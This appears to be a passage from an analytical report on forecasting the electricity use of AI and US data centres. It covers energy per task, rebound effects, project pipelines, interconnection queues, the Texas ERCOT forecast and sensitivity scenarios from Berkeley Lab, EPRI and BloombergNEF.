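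Multiplying the two gains gives about fourfold a year. The IEA itself estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported a 33-fold fall for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps in the year to May 2025. The difference probably comes from how companies run their models, such as keeping servers busier and sending easy questions to small models. Companies can repeat such savings only so many times. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2026), considered a total gain of 8 to 20 times. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) treats that as possible by about 2030. At tenfold a year, companies would reach the top of that range in 16 months.

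The choice of rate matters enormously over several years. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The amount of work they would have to do with that electricity depends on the rate of improvement:

| Improvement assumed | Gain per year | Gain over five years | Growth in work if electricity use triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 1.4-fold | 5.4-fold | 16-fold |
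| Chips and software | 4-fold | About 1,000-fold | About 3,000-fold |
| IEA's recent rate per task | 10-fold | 100,000-fold | 300,000-fold |

ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. A 300,000-fold increase would mean about 90,000 prompts a day for every person on Earth. If the IEA's projection is roughly right, either the gains per task will slow sharply or people will switch to much heavier tasks, and both are likely.

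### How much electricity does one task use?

The most complete database of AI's electricity use by task, from *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), has 134 estimates from 13 sources, covering 20 kinds of task. Sources often measure different things, so Bahi adjusted the estimates to cover the whole server plus cooling and other overhead, but not idle machines or training. Bahi then took the median of the most comparable estimates for each task.

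| Task | Typical value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Multiple of a short chat answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3.6 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 8.5 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 |
| One short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 |

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent plans a job, uses other software and checks its own results, so one instruction can set off many runs of the model. In each run the model may reread everything the agent has gathered so far. Long inputs take a lot of energy even without an agent. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use* estimates about 2.5 Wh for a question with 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) attached, and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000, or roughly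 200 pages.

The IEA calculates that video, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. In its example of an open model with 70 billion parameters, the GPUs use 0.05 Wh for a text answer and 7.6 Wh for the same kind of request with reasoning switched on. An agent that runs the model four to six times uses 1.14 Wh without reasoning and 50 Wh with it. These are benchmark results, and companies that serve millions of users probably use less energy per request. The figures also cover only the GPUs, not the rest of the server or the building, so Ritchie doubles the text figures to estimate the total.

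The IEA estimates that reasoning uses 150 times as much electricity as plain text. That ratio is ten times Bahi's, mostly because the IEA's plain-text figure is so low. The reasoning figures are close, at 7.6 Wh and 4.7 Wh, but both are uncertain. Nine of the ten estimates behind Bahi's figure come from one modelling study.

The evidence on agents is even more limited. Bahi's figures rest on the usage logs of two people who write code with agents. The estimates for one working session were 41 Wh and 600 Wh. Much of the uncertainty is about text that the model has already read and stored. No company has disclosed how much energy reusing that text takes, and estimates range from 1% to 25% of the energy needed to read it the first time.

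### Why one query is a poor basis for a forecast

Early forecasts of AI's electricity use often multiplied the energy of one chatbot query by a growing number of users. Mytton calls these forecasts weak extrapolations. They can be far too high or far too low.

Forecasts based on energy per query are too high when the per-query figure is old or comes from an inefficient test. The best-known figure, 3 Wh per ChatGPT request, dates from 2023, and Epoch AI later estimated a typical request at about a tenth of that. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, 3 Wh gives 2.7 TWh a year and 0.34 Wh gives 0.3 TWh. Oviedo and colleagues found that prominent public estimates were 4 to 20 times too high because they ignored how efficiently large companies serve requests. In Bahi's database, 33 estimates of a short chat answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh. But the five that describe ordinary production systems lie between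 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, so the energy use of simple chat is largely settled.

Multiplying the number of queries by the electricity a typical query uses gives a total that is too low. Companies usually publish the median, the value that half of all queries fall below, but the total depends on the mean, which a few demanding queries can raise well above the median. If nine queries use 0.3 Wh each and a tenth uses 6 Wh, the median is 0.3 Wh and the mean is 0.87 Wh. Garland and Heneghan modeled six kinds of request and found a median of 0.297 Wh, in line with the companies' figures, and a mean of 0.797 Wh. In their model, the most demanding 10% of requests used 58% of the electricity.

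Agents add to the error because users don't see most of the work they set off. Garland and Heneghan applied their model to an Australian university with 20,000 students:

| Scenario | Messages people send per year | Median × messages | Modelled electricity use | Shortfall factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, use as observed | 17.2 million | 5.1 MWh | 17.3 MWh | 3.4 |
| 2030, AI built into daily work | 64.6 million | 19 MWh | 287 MWh | 15 |

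In the 2030 scenario, each message leads to an average of 2.2 runs of the model, and agents account for 78% of the electricity, up from 8%. An estimate that used the mean instead of the median and counted every run would still capture only 39% of the total, because agents' runs involve much more text than ordinary chat. The scenario is a stress test that keeps efficiency at today's level, and its assumptions about agents don't come from university records. Efficiency would have to improve 17-fold by 2030 to hold electricity use at the 2026 level. An eightfold gain would leave the university using twice as much as now. A 5.3-fold gain would be enough to match the electricity use in another 2026 scenario, in which the university buys licences and trains its staff.

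Global demand shows the same sensitivity. If a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, they draw an average of 1 GW. With five short chat answers each per day, they would draw 0.07 GW. With twenty chat answers and ten agent tasks each, they would draw 63 GW, which is close to the average power Gartner projects for all the world's data centres in 2026. A usage-based forecast for 2030 therefore depends mostly on a guess about how many tasks people will give to agents.

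Chat accounts for little of the electricity that AI uses. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year even at a generous 1 Wh each. That is 4% of the 95 TWh that Gartner attributes to AI servers in 2025. *The real energy use of agentic AI*, an article by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reposted by Skeptical Science, notes the same mismatch between tiny per-query figures and very large totals. The rest presumably goes to training, video, agents, business software and older kinds of AI, but no company has published a breakdown. Ostrovsky reports that developers use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run. Including a share of development brings the energy use of a free chatbot's reply to about 0.6 Wh. Forecasts based only on the energy used to generate a reply omit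 development.

### When does cheaper AI use more electricity?

In 1865 the economist William Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption, because people found new uses for the cheaper power. Economists call this extra use a rebound and measure it as a share of the expected saving. If an efficiency gain should save 10 TWh but saves only 6 TWh, the rebound is 40%. At 100% the saving disappears, and above 100% total use rises, which economists call backfire.

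For AI, the size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that the cost of a task is proportional to the electricity it uses, and that companies pass savings on to customers. If efficiency improves by a factor g and the elasticity is ε, then:

tasks after ÷ tasks before = g^ε

electricity after ÷ electricity before = g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)

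Efficiency gains raise total electricity use only if the price elasticity of demand, ε, is greater than 1 in magnitude. A service that handles 100 million tasks a day at 1 Wh each uses 100 MWh a day. If efficiency doubles, each task needs 0.5 Wh and costs half as much. The service then uses more electricity than before only if it handles more than 200 million tasks a day.

With an elasticity of 0.5, customers ask for 1.41 times as many tasks (2^0.5). The service handles 141 million tasks a day and uses 71 MWh. It saves 29 MWh instead of the 50 MWh it would have saved without the extra use, so the rebound is 41%.

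With an elasticity of 1.2, customers ask for 2.3 times as many tasks, and the service uses 115 MWh a day, 15% more than before. The rebound is 130%.

In most of the economy, rebound cancels only part of the saving. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which a 5% improvement in efficiency cuts energy use by 3.5% at first (a 30% rebound) and by 2.5% in the long run (a 50% rebound). Rebound could be different for AI because the technology is new and people are still finding uses for it.

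Researchers have begun to estimate the elasticity for AI directly. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. They put the short-run elasticity just above 1 and concluded that the scope for a Jevons effect is limited. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, gives a lower figure: models that cost 10% less were used 0.5 to 0.7% more. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) lists three earlier estimates for cloud computing in general.

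| Market | Elasticity | Change in electricity use if efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Language models on OpenRouter, compared with one another | 0.05–0.07 | −48% |
| Cloud servers at spot and on-demand prices | About 0.5 | −29% |
| Cloud servers, by type of virtual machine | 0.63–0.94 | −23% to −4% |
| Language models, short run | Just above 1 | Slight rise |
| Amazon's public cloud in 2013 | 1.2 | +15% |

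The OpenRouter comparison is the least useful of these for forecasting. It compares different models at one point in time, and the expensive ones are usually better, which hides much of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues' estimate is more useful, but it measures how existing customers respond soon after a price change. Companies may take years to redesign their work around cheap agents, so the long-run elasticity is probably higher.

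Customers can also respond to an efficiency gain by choosing better models. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), summarizing a talk by Fradkin, the average price customers paid stayed fairly flat even as the price of a given level of intelligence fell, so many must have moved to better models. A forecaster who assumes people in 2030 will still use models of today's quality will therefore underestimate the electricity per task.

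The cost of a task may also not fall in proportion to its electricity use, because chips cost an AI company far more than the power to run them. If electricity is a tenth of the cost of a task, a chip that halves the electricity but costs the same and works no faster would lower the price by only 5%. With an elasticity of 1.2, use of AI would rise by about 6% and electricity use would fall by 47%. Software that halves the time a task occupies the chip halves nearly the whole cost, so use of AI rises 2.3-fold, as in the example above. Software gains, which have been faster than hardware gains, are therefore also more likely to cause backfire.

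Growth in AI use doesn't prove that efficiency gains caused it. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), Meta found that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite efficiency gains, because the gains led its staff to develop new uses. But some of those uses would have appeared anyway. The IEA reports that major AI providers tripled their active users and increased their revenue fivefold in a year. Nobody knows how much of that growth came from lower prices and how much from better models.

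### A long-run model of the United States

Kim and colleagues used the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), a long-run model of the economy, energy supply, land use and emissions. In March 2026 they added AI computing to it as a new industry that competes with other users for electricity. Demand for AI computing in the model depends on income and price.

The baseline of 420 TWh for US AI data centres in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050 assumes that energy per computation stays fixed. In the Slow path, efficiency improves by about 180% per decade, or 11% a year. In the Rapid path, it improves by 34% a year until 2035, which is close to the recent rate for chips. The Rapid path's result is implausibly low, and Kim and colleagues use it only as a stress test. If efficiency improved at the Rapid rate from 2023, each computation in 2030 would need about an eighth of the electricity. The same amount of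 computing would then use roughly 50 TWh instead of 420 TWh, slightly more than the top of EPRI's range for AI in the United States today.

The Rapid path's figure is so low because demand grows slowly in the model. In the baseline, electricity use rises in step with computing, so an increase from 420 to 830 TWh between 2030 and 2050 means computing grows by only 3.5% a year. If efficiency improves faster than that, electricity use must fall. But the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the latest year for which Epoch AI has an estimate. The study shows how efficiency gains would reduce electricity use if demand grew at the pace of an ordinary industry, but demand for AI is growing much faster.

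Kim and colleagues also varied the two elasticities.

| Elasticity | Values tested | Effect on AI's electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.2, 0.7 (baseline), 1.2 | Within 5% of the baseline |
| Income | 1.6, 2.5 (baseline), 3.5 | About 150% higher by mid-century at 3.5 |

Income elasticity is the percentage by which demand rises when income rises by 1%. If it is 2.5, demand for computing grows by about 5% a year in an economy that grows by 2% a year. Kim and colleagues conclude that economic growth matters much more than prices. But they tested the price elasticities with efficiency fixed, so their tests did not include the large fall in prices that would cause a rebound. The small effect of price in their results is therefore weak evidence about whether cheaper AI would lead to backfire.

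Another problem is that the baseline uses an income elasticity of 2.5, although the appendix gives a range of 1.6 to 2.0 for comparable services and describes values up to 2.5 as aggressive adoption. The 420 TWh for AI data centres is also almost the same as the IEA's 426 TWh for all US data centres in 2030, so the new industry seems to represent conventional computing too. The study's method is therefore safer to use than its totals.

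### Will efficiency absorb the growth again?

Optimists point to the last time people feared a surge in data-centre electricity use. In the years after 2015, according to *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026), the work that data centres did grew by 340% while their energy use rose by only 20 to 70%. The electricity used per unit of work therefore fell by 61 to 73%. Mytton, who reviewed 258 earlier estimates of data-centre energy use, distrusts the highest new forecasts because companies that pay for electricity and chips have a strong incentive to use less of both. Amazon says its Trainium3 chip gives 30 to 40% more performance for the price than its predecessor.

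But Mytton also explains why the earlier savings may not be repeated. Much of them came from moving work out of small, half-empty company server rooms and into large cloud data centres, where one machine could do the work of several. The leading AI companies started in such data centres, so they can't save electricity by making that move. Based on the IEA's figures, going from a PUE of 1.6 to 1.2 cuts a site's total electricity use by a quarter, but the specialised sites that house AI servers are already below 1.2 and have little left to save this way.

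This argument is right about buildings but doesn't show that overall efficiency will improve more slowly than before. AI companies can still improve their chips and models and run their servers closer to capacity. The tenfold fall in energy per task that the IEA reports for one year is a bigger gain than data centres made in the whole earlier period.

Demand is the more important difference. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that earlier efficiency gains saved energy because people wanted only a finite amount of computing. A company that moved its payroll to the cloud, for example, didn't run the payroll ten times as often. Chat has a similar limit. The IEA estimates that the electricity data centres use today could produce more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. This limit doesn't apply to agents, which can work without anyone reading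 or waiting. Customers will stop buying more of that work when it earns them nothing, but the fivefold rise in AI companies' revenue suggests that they haven't reached that point.

In 2025, the latest full year of data, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity even though energy per task fell at least tenfold. If the tenfold fall had applied to everything they did, they would have done 15 times as much work. This supports the pessimists, who expect total electricity use to keep rising despite efficiency gains. But 2025 was a weak test, because a company that is short of chips uses a more efficient model to do more work on the same machines. A better test will come when chip supply catches up with demand. If efficiency is then improving faster than demand is growing, companies will order fewer chips or leave more of them idle, which will reduce shipments and the draw fraction.

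The IEA's High Efficiency Case keeps demand for AI the same as in its central projection but assumes that companies choose smaller models where these are good enough, and perhaps move some work onto users' devices. In its 2026 update, the IEA delayed the point at which electricity use in this scenario falls below the central projection, because investment is strong and people are adopting agents quickly.

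## How many of the planned data centres will be built?

Pipeline-based forecasters start from data centres, because chips use electricity only once they are installed in a building with a power supply. Developers have announced far more data centres than they have built. In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues used a commercial database of US sites whose totals imply that about 44 GW of data centres were operating in July 2025 and about 180 GW were under construction or in planning. Developers had opened 13 GW in the previous year. At that pace, building the 180 GW would take about 14 years, so the forecast for 2030 depends on how much of it they finish by then.

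### From a list of projects to electricity use

The calculation for each group of projects is:

annual electricity use (TWh) = planned capacity (GW) × completion rate × ramp factor × load factor × 8.76

Xie and colleagues use a similar method. The completion rate is the share of listed capacity that developers finish by the forecast year, and the load factor here is average power divided by the capacity in use. If developers plan 100 GW and finish 60 GW, and the ramp factor is 0.8 and the load factor 0.6, the new sites draw 28.8 GW on average and use 252 TWh a year. The forecaster repeats this calculation for each stage of development and adds the demand from sites already running.

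Forecasters seldom publish all of these numbers. *2025 Large Load Literature Review* (Frick and Srinivasan, 2025) reports that the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, reviewed more than two dozen forecasts of large new loads and found their methods inconsistent and opaque. The group asked forecasters to state five things about new loads: how many projects go ahead, when they connect, how much of the requested power they end up using, how fast they reach that level, and how their use varies over time.

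EPRI is unusually clear about its completion rates. It sorts projects by stage and gives each stage a different rate in each scenario:

| Stage of project | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under construction | Most | All | All |
| Advanced planning | 25% | 75% | All |
| Early planning | None | 10% | 30% |
| Data centres' share of US electricity in 2030 | 9% | 13% | 17% |

Most of the range comes from projects not yet under construction. A hypothetical pipeline might have 20 GW under construction, 40 GW in advanced planning and 100 GW in early planning. If "most" means 80%, the Low rules give 26 GW of new capacity by 2030, the Medium rules 60 GW and the High rules 90 GW. Sites already under construction account for only 4 GW of the 64 GW difference between Low and High.

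Even data centres under construction may not open on time. The research firm Sightline Climate found that about a third of the US data centres due to open in 2026 may open late or never, partly because power and grid equipment are in short supply (reported in Marshall, 2026, *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*). A delay affects a forecast for 2030 only if it pushes a site's opening past that year, so a slip from 2026 to 2027 makes no difference.

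EPRI's 2030 range is about 60% higher than the one it published in 2024, when its scenarios ran from 5 to 11% of US electricity. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) attributes the increase to faster development. EPRI describes a surge over 18 months in projects both announced and under construction. But in the database that Rosenberg and colleagues used, planned and unfinished capacity rose by 168% in a year, while operating capacity rose by 42%. If developers are announcing more than they can finish, completion rates should fall as the list of projects grows, and a forecaster who kept the old rates would overestimate how much will be built.

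The EPRI scenarios also imply that data centres will use a larger share of their capacity than they do now. In 2024 they drew roughly 21 GW on average, about half of the 35 to 44 GW of nominal IT capacity that Blanford and colleagues estimate. In the 2030 scenarios that share is 70 to 80%. AI sites may well run more steadily than older ones, but if the share stayed at 53%, the High scenario would come to about 610 TWh instead of 793 TWh with the same buildings.

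### Checking the list site by site

Rosenberg and colleagues investigated individual projects in Texas instead of applying one rate to each stage. Their study was for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, and the team came from ERCOT and the consultancy DNV. They checked 41 of the 407 Texas sites in the database and 40 of the 244 entries in a log of connection requests. They used press reports, permits, satellite images and interviews with developers to assign each site an opening year and a size, then extended the results to the sites they hadn't checked.

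| Installed capacity in the ERCOT region (GW) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.2 | 13.7 | 19.4 | 39.8 | 44.8 |
| Base | 10.2 | 14.7 | 35.8 | 43.9 | 44.8 |
| High | 10.2 | 30.7 | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

The three cases differ by a factor of two in 2027 but hardly at all by 2030, because they differ mostly in when projects open. The Low case delays projects by one or two years and allows for some failures, but still reaches about the same total as the Base case by 2030. This implies that developers will finish nearly every project the study found credible. That assumption is close to EPRI's High rules and looks optimistic, because the Base case has 21 GW opening in Texas during 2027 alone, while the whole country added 13 GW in the year to July 2025.

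The study is more valuable for its measurements of how much power sites use after they open. ERCOT supplied power readings from 54 data centres. Among those with at least four and a half years of data, peak demand levelled off at 40 to 50% of the approved grid connection after about two years. Average use was around 20% of the connection for the first 1,000 days and rose to 30% after five and a half years, when the record ends.

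Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use, on average, 50% of their grid connection capacity. This assumption matters as much as the completion rate, because data centres with 100 GW of connections would use 438 TWh a year at 50% and 263 TWh at 30%. The Texas readings are a poor sample of what developers are building now, since only six of the 54 sites were large AI centres and 13 were cryptocurrency mines, but unlike the 50%, they are measurements.

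### Why connection requests overstate demand

Utilities and grid operators make their own forecasts and use them to decide what power plants and lines to build. A developer who wants power applies to the local utility, which puts the application in an interconnection queue and studies whether the grid can serve it. The utility also uses the queue to predict demand. If a data centre applies for 100 MW from 2030, that figure can go into the utility's forecast for 2030, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential* explains. The grid operator then combines the forecasts of the utilities in its region.

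One building can enter this process several times, because developers apply to several utilities at once and drop the applications that move slowly or cost too much, a practice called queue shopping. In *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers*, a talk to Ohio manufacturers, Koomey (2026) warned that many utilities treat such enquiries as real demand. *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey, 2026), a guide for regulators written with the research group GridLab, more cautiously calls inflated and duplicate requests an open question that may lead to overestimates. It advises regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth.

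Suppose a developer wants one 300 MW connection and applies to three utilities, adding 900 MW to their queues. Each utility reasonably assumes a 50% chance that the project goes ahead, so their forecasts add up to 450 MW, although the developer will build at most 300 MW. If the finished site peaks at 45% of its connection, as in Texas, the real demand is 135 MW, or 15% of the amount in the queues. The utilities can overcount in this way even if each judges its own application well, because none of them can see the other two.

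Speculative projects also inflate the queues, because applying has been easy. In Texas, a company only had to fill out an information form to join the queue, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. When the utility AEP Ohio imposed stricter requirements on data-centre applicants in 2025, its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the 17 GW that left may have been real projects that moved to another state, so the drop may overstate how much of the queue was speculative.

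James Burke, the chief executive of the power company Vistra, has said that queues may overstate demand by three to five times. Vistra would gain from high expectations of demand, which makes his remark more believable.

Utilities have little incentive to correct the numbers. Regulators usually let them earn a return on what they invest in lines and power plants, so a utility allowed 7% would earn about $70 million in the first year from $1 billion of new equipment. Koomey lists this incentive along with that of technology companies, which want spare capacity available in case they decide to build. If the data centres aren't built, other customers pay most of the cost of the unused equipment through their bills, which was London Economics International's main concern.

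Caution, as well as profit, encourages utilities to forecast high demand. A utility that plans for too little demand risks blackouts, which are more dangerous than high bills. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes cases of planning for too little and too much. In August 2020, California's demand exceeded its planners' targets during a heatwave, and nearly half a million people lost power. In the 1970s, the Washington Public Power System began five nuclear plants based on a forecast that regional demand would keep growing by 7% a year. It finished one and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, and some customers in the region are still paying for the unfinished plants.

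None of this measures how much utilities exaggerate, and their published forecasts are much lower than their queues. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) added up the forecasts and found 166 GW of growth in peak demand over five years, with data centres making up about 55%, or 90 GW. The consultancy's slides for NASEO, the association of state energy officials, compare the 90 GW with about 65 GW of scheduled projects and about 60 GW implied by chip shipments. By that comparison, utilities' forecasts were about 40% too high in late 2025. This is far less than Burke's figure of three to five times because utilities had already discounted many of the requests.

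Forecasters discount planned projects in different ways. PJM, the largest US grid operator, covers 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and relies on local transmission companies to report large new loads. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's household customers, complained that these companies apply widely varying standards to data-centre projects and don't disclose their thresholds. It calculated that the additions the companies requested for PJM's 2026 forecast would far exceed recent forecasts of data-centre growth for the entire country.

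### Texas sets aside its own forecast

The most extreme forecast came from Texas, where ERCOT (2026) projected in April 2026 that demand in its region would reach 368 GW by 2032. Its record demand is 85.5 GW, set in August 2023. Data centres made up more than 235 GW of the projection, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Can Texas' power grid handle the meteoric rise of AI data centers?*. By comparison, S&P Global forecast 183 GW for data centres nationwide in 2030. A year earlier, ERCOT's adjusted forecast for data centres in its region was 37.9 GW in 2030.

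ERCOT published the 368 GW figure because new state rules required it to use what the utilities reported. Its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, immediately said the figure exceeded expected growth, and ERCOT said in the press release that it was not a prediction of what developers would build. The state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, then considered how to lower it. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered two methods.

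The first method was to use a historical completion rate. In 2025, ERCOT had asked for information about planned computing sites, some of which were expected to be running by 1 March 2026. It could calculate what share of those sites had met that date and reduce the whole forecast accordingly. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that such rates come from projects close to completion, while projects due years later have more chances to fail. ERCOT's 2025 forecast had the same weakness.

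ERCOT preferred the other method, which was to judge the projects themselves. In its new review process, Batch Zero, it studies projects of 75 MW or more together and sorts them into three groups. Base Load is for mature projects that have finished their grid studies and will get all the power they asked for. Studied Load is for projects that may get only part of what they asked for. Everything else is Excluded Load and waits for a later batch. ERCOT expected just over 100 GW of the more than 450 GW of requests to qualify for the first two groups, a little under a quarter, which fits Burke's range. In June the commission told ERCOT to base its forecast on the Base Load group.

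Counting only mature projects introduces a different bias. Such a forecast will be fairly reliable for the next two or three years, but a Base Load forecast gives no weight to the Studied and Excluded projects, some of which will be running by 2032. Oncor alone, one of the state's utilities, had more than 180 GW of large requests in its queue in May, according to Berkeley Lab (2026). If only a tenth of that were built, it would equal a fifth of ERCOT's record demand.

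The results were due in August. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on all new data-centre connections until ERCOT and the commission had audited every request. Projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and hoped to finish by December. Officials said that the pause could affect the new forecast too (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

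BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data-centre load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). In BloombergNEF's base case, the whole United States adds about 71 GW between the end of 2025 and 2030, though much of the Texan load may have been due after 2030.

The pause also shows that projects don't fail independently, which forecasts based on completion rates can miss. If a forecaster had 100 projects of 1 GW, each with a separate 50% chance of success, the total would almost certainly fall between 40 and 60 GW. But one governor's order can stop all of a state's projects at once, and a fall in AI investment or the loss of a tax break could also stop many together. At least nine states have considered repealing their tax breaks. With these shared risks, a total of 25 or 75 GW would be unsurprising. EPRI's wide range is more realistic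 than a precise total made by adding up hundreds of separate probabilities.

### BloombergNEF's two forecasts

BloombergNEF's July 2026 forecasts of US data-centre capacity differ widely depending on whether they are based on planned projects or chip sales. The base case, which uses the projects BloombergNEF considers likely to go ahead, reaches 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. The chip-based case is 42 GW higher in 2030, at about 160 GW. Utility Dive reports that the gap widens to 63 GW by 2033, so BloombergNEF doesn't expect builders to catch up by then.

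If data centres drew half their capacity on average, 42 GW would use 184 TWh a year, nearly as much as all US data centres used in 2024. The mismatch is larger than 42 GW, because part of the 118 GW is needed for conventional computing, which the chip-based case leaves out. If conventional computing took 40 GW, 78 GW would be left for AI, about half of what the chips would need.

The two cases can't both come true. If developers finish only the capacity in the base case, American buyers won't be able to run all the chips that makers expect to deliver to them. They could retire older servers early to free up power, or put some of the new chips in other countries. Otherwise they would order fewer chips, and the chip forecast would turn out too high. If the chip-based case is right, developers will have to build much faster than the historic rates BloombergNEF applied to its project list. The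 firm's analysts attributed the uncertainty to the growing size of projects, the availability of power, and how efficiently developers learn to build.

Less than a year earlier, Grid Strategies had found that chip shipments implied only about 60 GW of growth, less than utilities expected. BloombergNEF's chip-based case implies about 113 GW, so chip forecasts no longer support the argument that utilities expect too much growth nationally, but they can't be used to judge whether a particular utility's queue is real.

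### What the lists leave out

Project lists can also make a forecast too low, because they include only what developers have announced. The Texas study's pipeline forecast, for example, rises by about 34 GW between 2025 and 2028 but by less than 1 GW in the next two years, because the list has no projects announced after 2025. To forecast further ahead, Rosenberg and colleagues instead took national growth rates from other forecasters and estimated Texas's share of the growth from factors such as population, industrial electricity prices and fibre-optic cables.

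How many years ahead a list of planned data centres can cover depends on how long they take to develop. Developers in Texas reported four to six years for planning and permits, then one and a half to two and a half years for construction. At that pace, almost every site that opens by 2030 should already be on a list. But in the same study, the pipeline tripled in a single year and most of it is shown opening in 2027 and 2028, so many developers must be moving much faster. EPRI considers today's announcements a useful guide up to 2030 and expects later growth to depend on projects not yet announced.

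BloombergNEF's list of data-centre projects grew by about 100 GW in a year. It now contains more than 70 projects of at least 1 GW, a size its analysts considered large only a year earlier, and some are as big as 10 GW. These additions explain much of the 52% rise in its 2030 forecast since December. Its forecast for 2025 had also turned out too low. A completion rate that looks sensible for the current list will give too low a total if developers add another 100 GW next year and finish even a tenth of it by 2030.

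Connection requests also leave out some data centres that will generate their own power. Marshall cites a study by the research firm Cleanview, which found that about a third of planned data centres would be "behind the meter", meaning powered by generators on their own site, mostly gas-fired. If a third of planned capacity never applied for a grid connection, every 100 GW in the queues would leave another 50 GW uncounted. The actual amount left out is smaller, because some of these sites will also want grid power, as a backup or once a connection becomes available, and so will appear in a queue.

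EPRI's scenarios include power generated on site. Grid operators have less reason to count it, because they only need to know what their lines must carry. Duplicate requests can therefore make a grid operator's forecast too high for planning new lines, even though the forecast leaves out gas-powered sites that belong in a national total.

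## Which assumptions account for most of the disagreement?

When a forecast is a product of factors, a 10% increase in any one of them, such as the number of chips, the draw fraction or the PUE, raises the estimate of AI's electricity use by 10%. One assumption therefore accounts for more of the disagreement than another only when forecasters' values for it differ more. Forecasts of how many chips will be running in 2030 can differ by a factor of two, while the PUE of sites that house AI servers probably can't vary by more than about 15%.

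### The spread within one model

Berkeley Lab publishes how its forecast changes when it varies one input at a time. Smith and colleagues ran four such scenarios, plus the upper and lower bounds.

| Scenario | What changes | US data centres in 2030 | Difference from central case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | – | 649 TWh | – |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer accelerators | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
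| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | Four years of service instead of five | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| High Inference Energy | Inference utilization and idle power at 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh | +20.6% |
| Lower bound | Every input at its lowest value | 521 TWh | −19.6% |
| Upper bound | Every input at its highest value | 843 TWh | +29.9% |

Cutting accelerators by 15% lowers total electricity demand by only 10.8% because conventional servers, storage and networks stay the same in the scenario. The cut removes 71 TWh, so accelerated servers and their cooling must use about 473 TWh (71 ÷ 0.15), or 73% of the total. The other 176 TWh hardly changes between scenarios.

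The 473 TWh and 176 TWh figures are enough to reproduce both bounds. The lower bound starts from 473 TWh, multiplied by 0.85 for fewer accelerators, 0.875 for a shorter service life and 0.986 for training servers that run at 75% utilization instead of 80%. That gives 347 TWh, and adding the 176 TWh brings the total to 523 TWh, compared with the published 521 TWh. For the upper bound, the factors are 1.03 for more custom chips, 1.06 for a service life of 5.5 years and 1.29 for the higher draw fraction. Adding the same 176 TWh gives 842 TWh, compared with the published 843 TWh.

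On a log scale, the draw fraction accounts for about 41% of the distance between the two bounds, shipments for 30% and service life for 29%. These shares depend on how far Smith and colleagues chose to move each input. They never raise GPU shipments above IDC's forecast, even in the upper bound, although recent sales have grown much faster than that forecast implies. If only the growth in accelerated server shipments changed, from about 20% to 30% a year from 2024, the same method would give roughly 860 TWh, which is above the upper bound. The scenarios also don't vary the share of rated power that a busy server draws. Moving it from 70% to 60% or 80%, the range in the 2024 report, would change the 2030 total by about 6% either way.

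The two bounds mark the edges of one set of assumptions, and neither comes with a probability. The upper bound requires five inputs to be high at once. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being that high, all five would be that high in one case in 100,000. Independent errors partly cancel, so they are usually combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Applied to the four single scenarios, this method gives a range of about 557 to 783 TWh, much narrower than 521 to 843.

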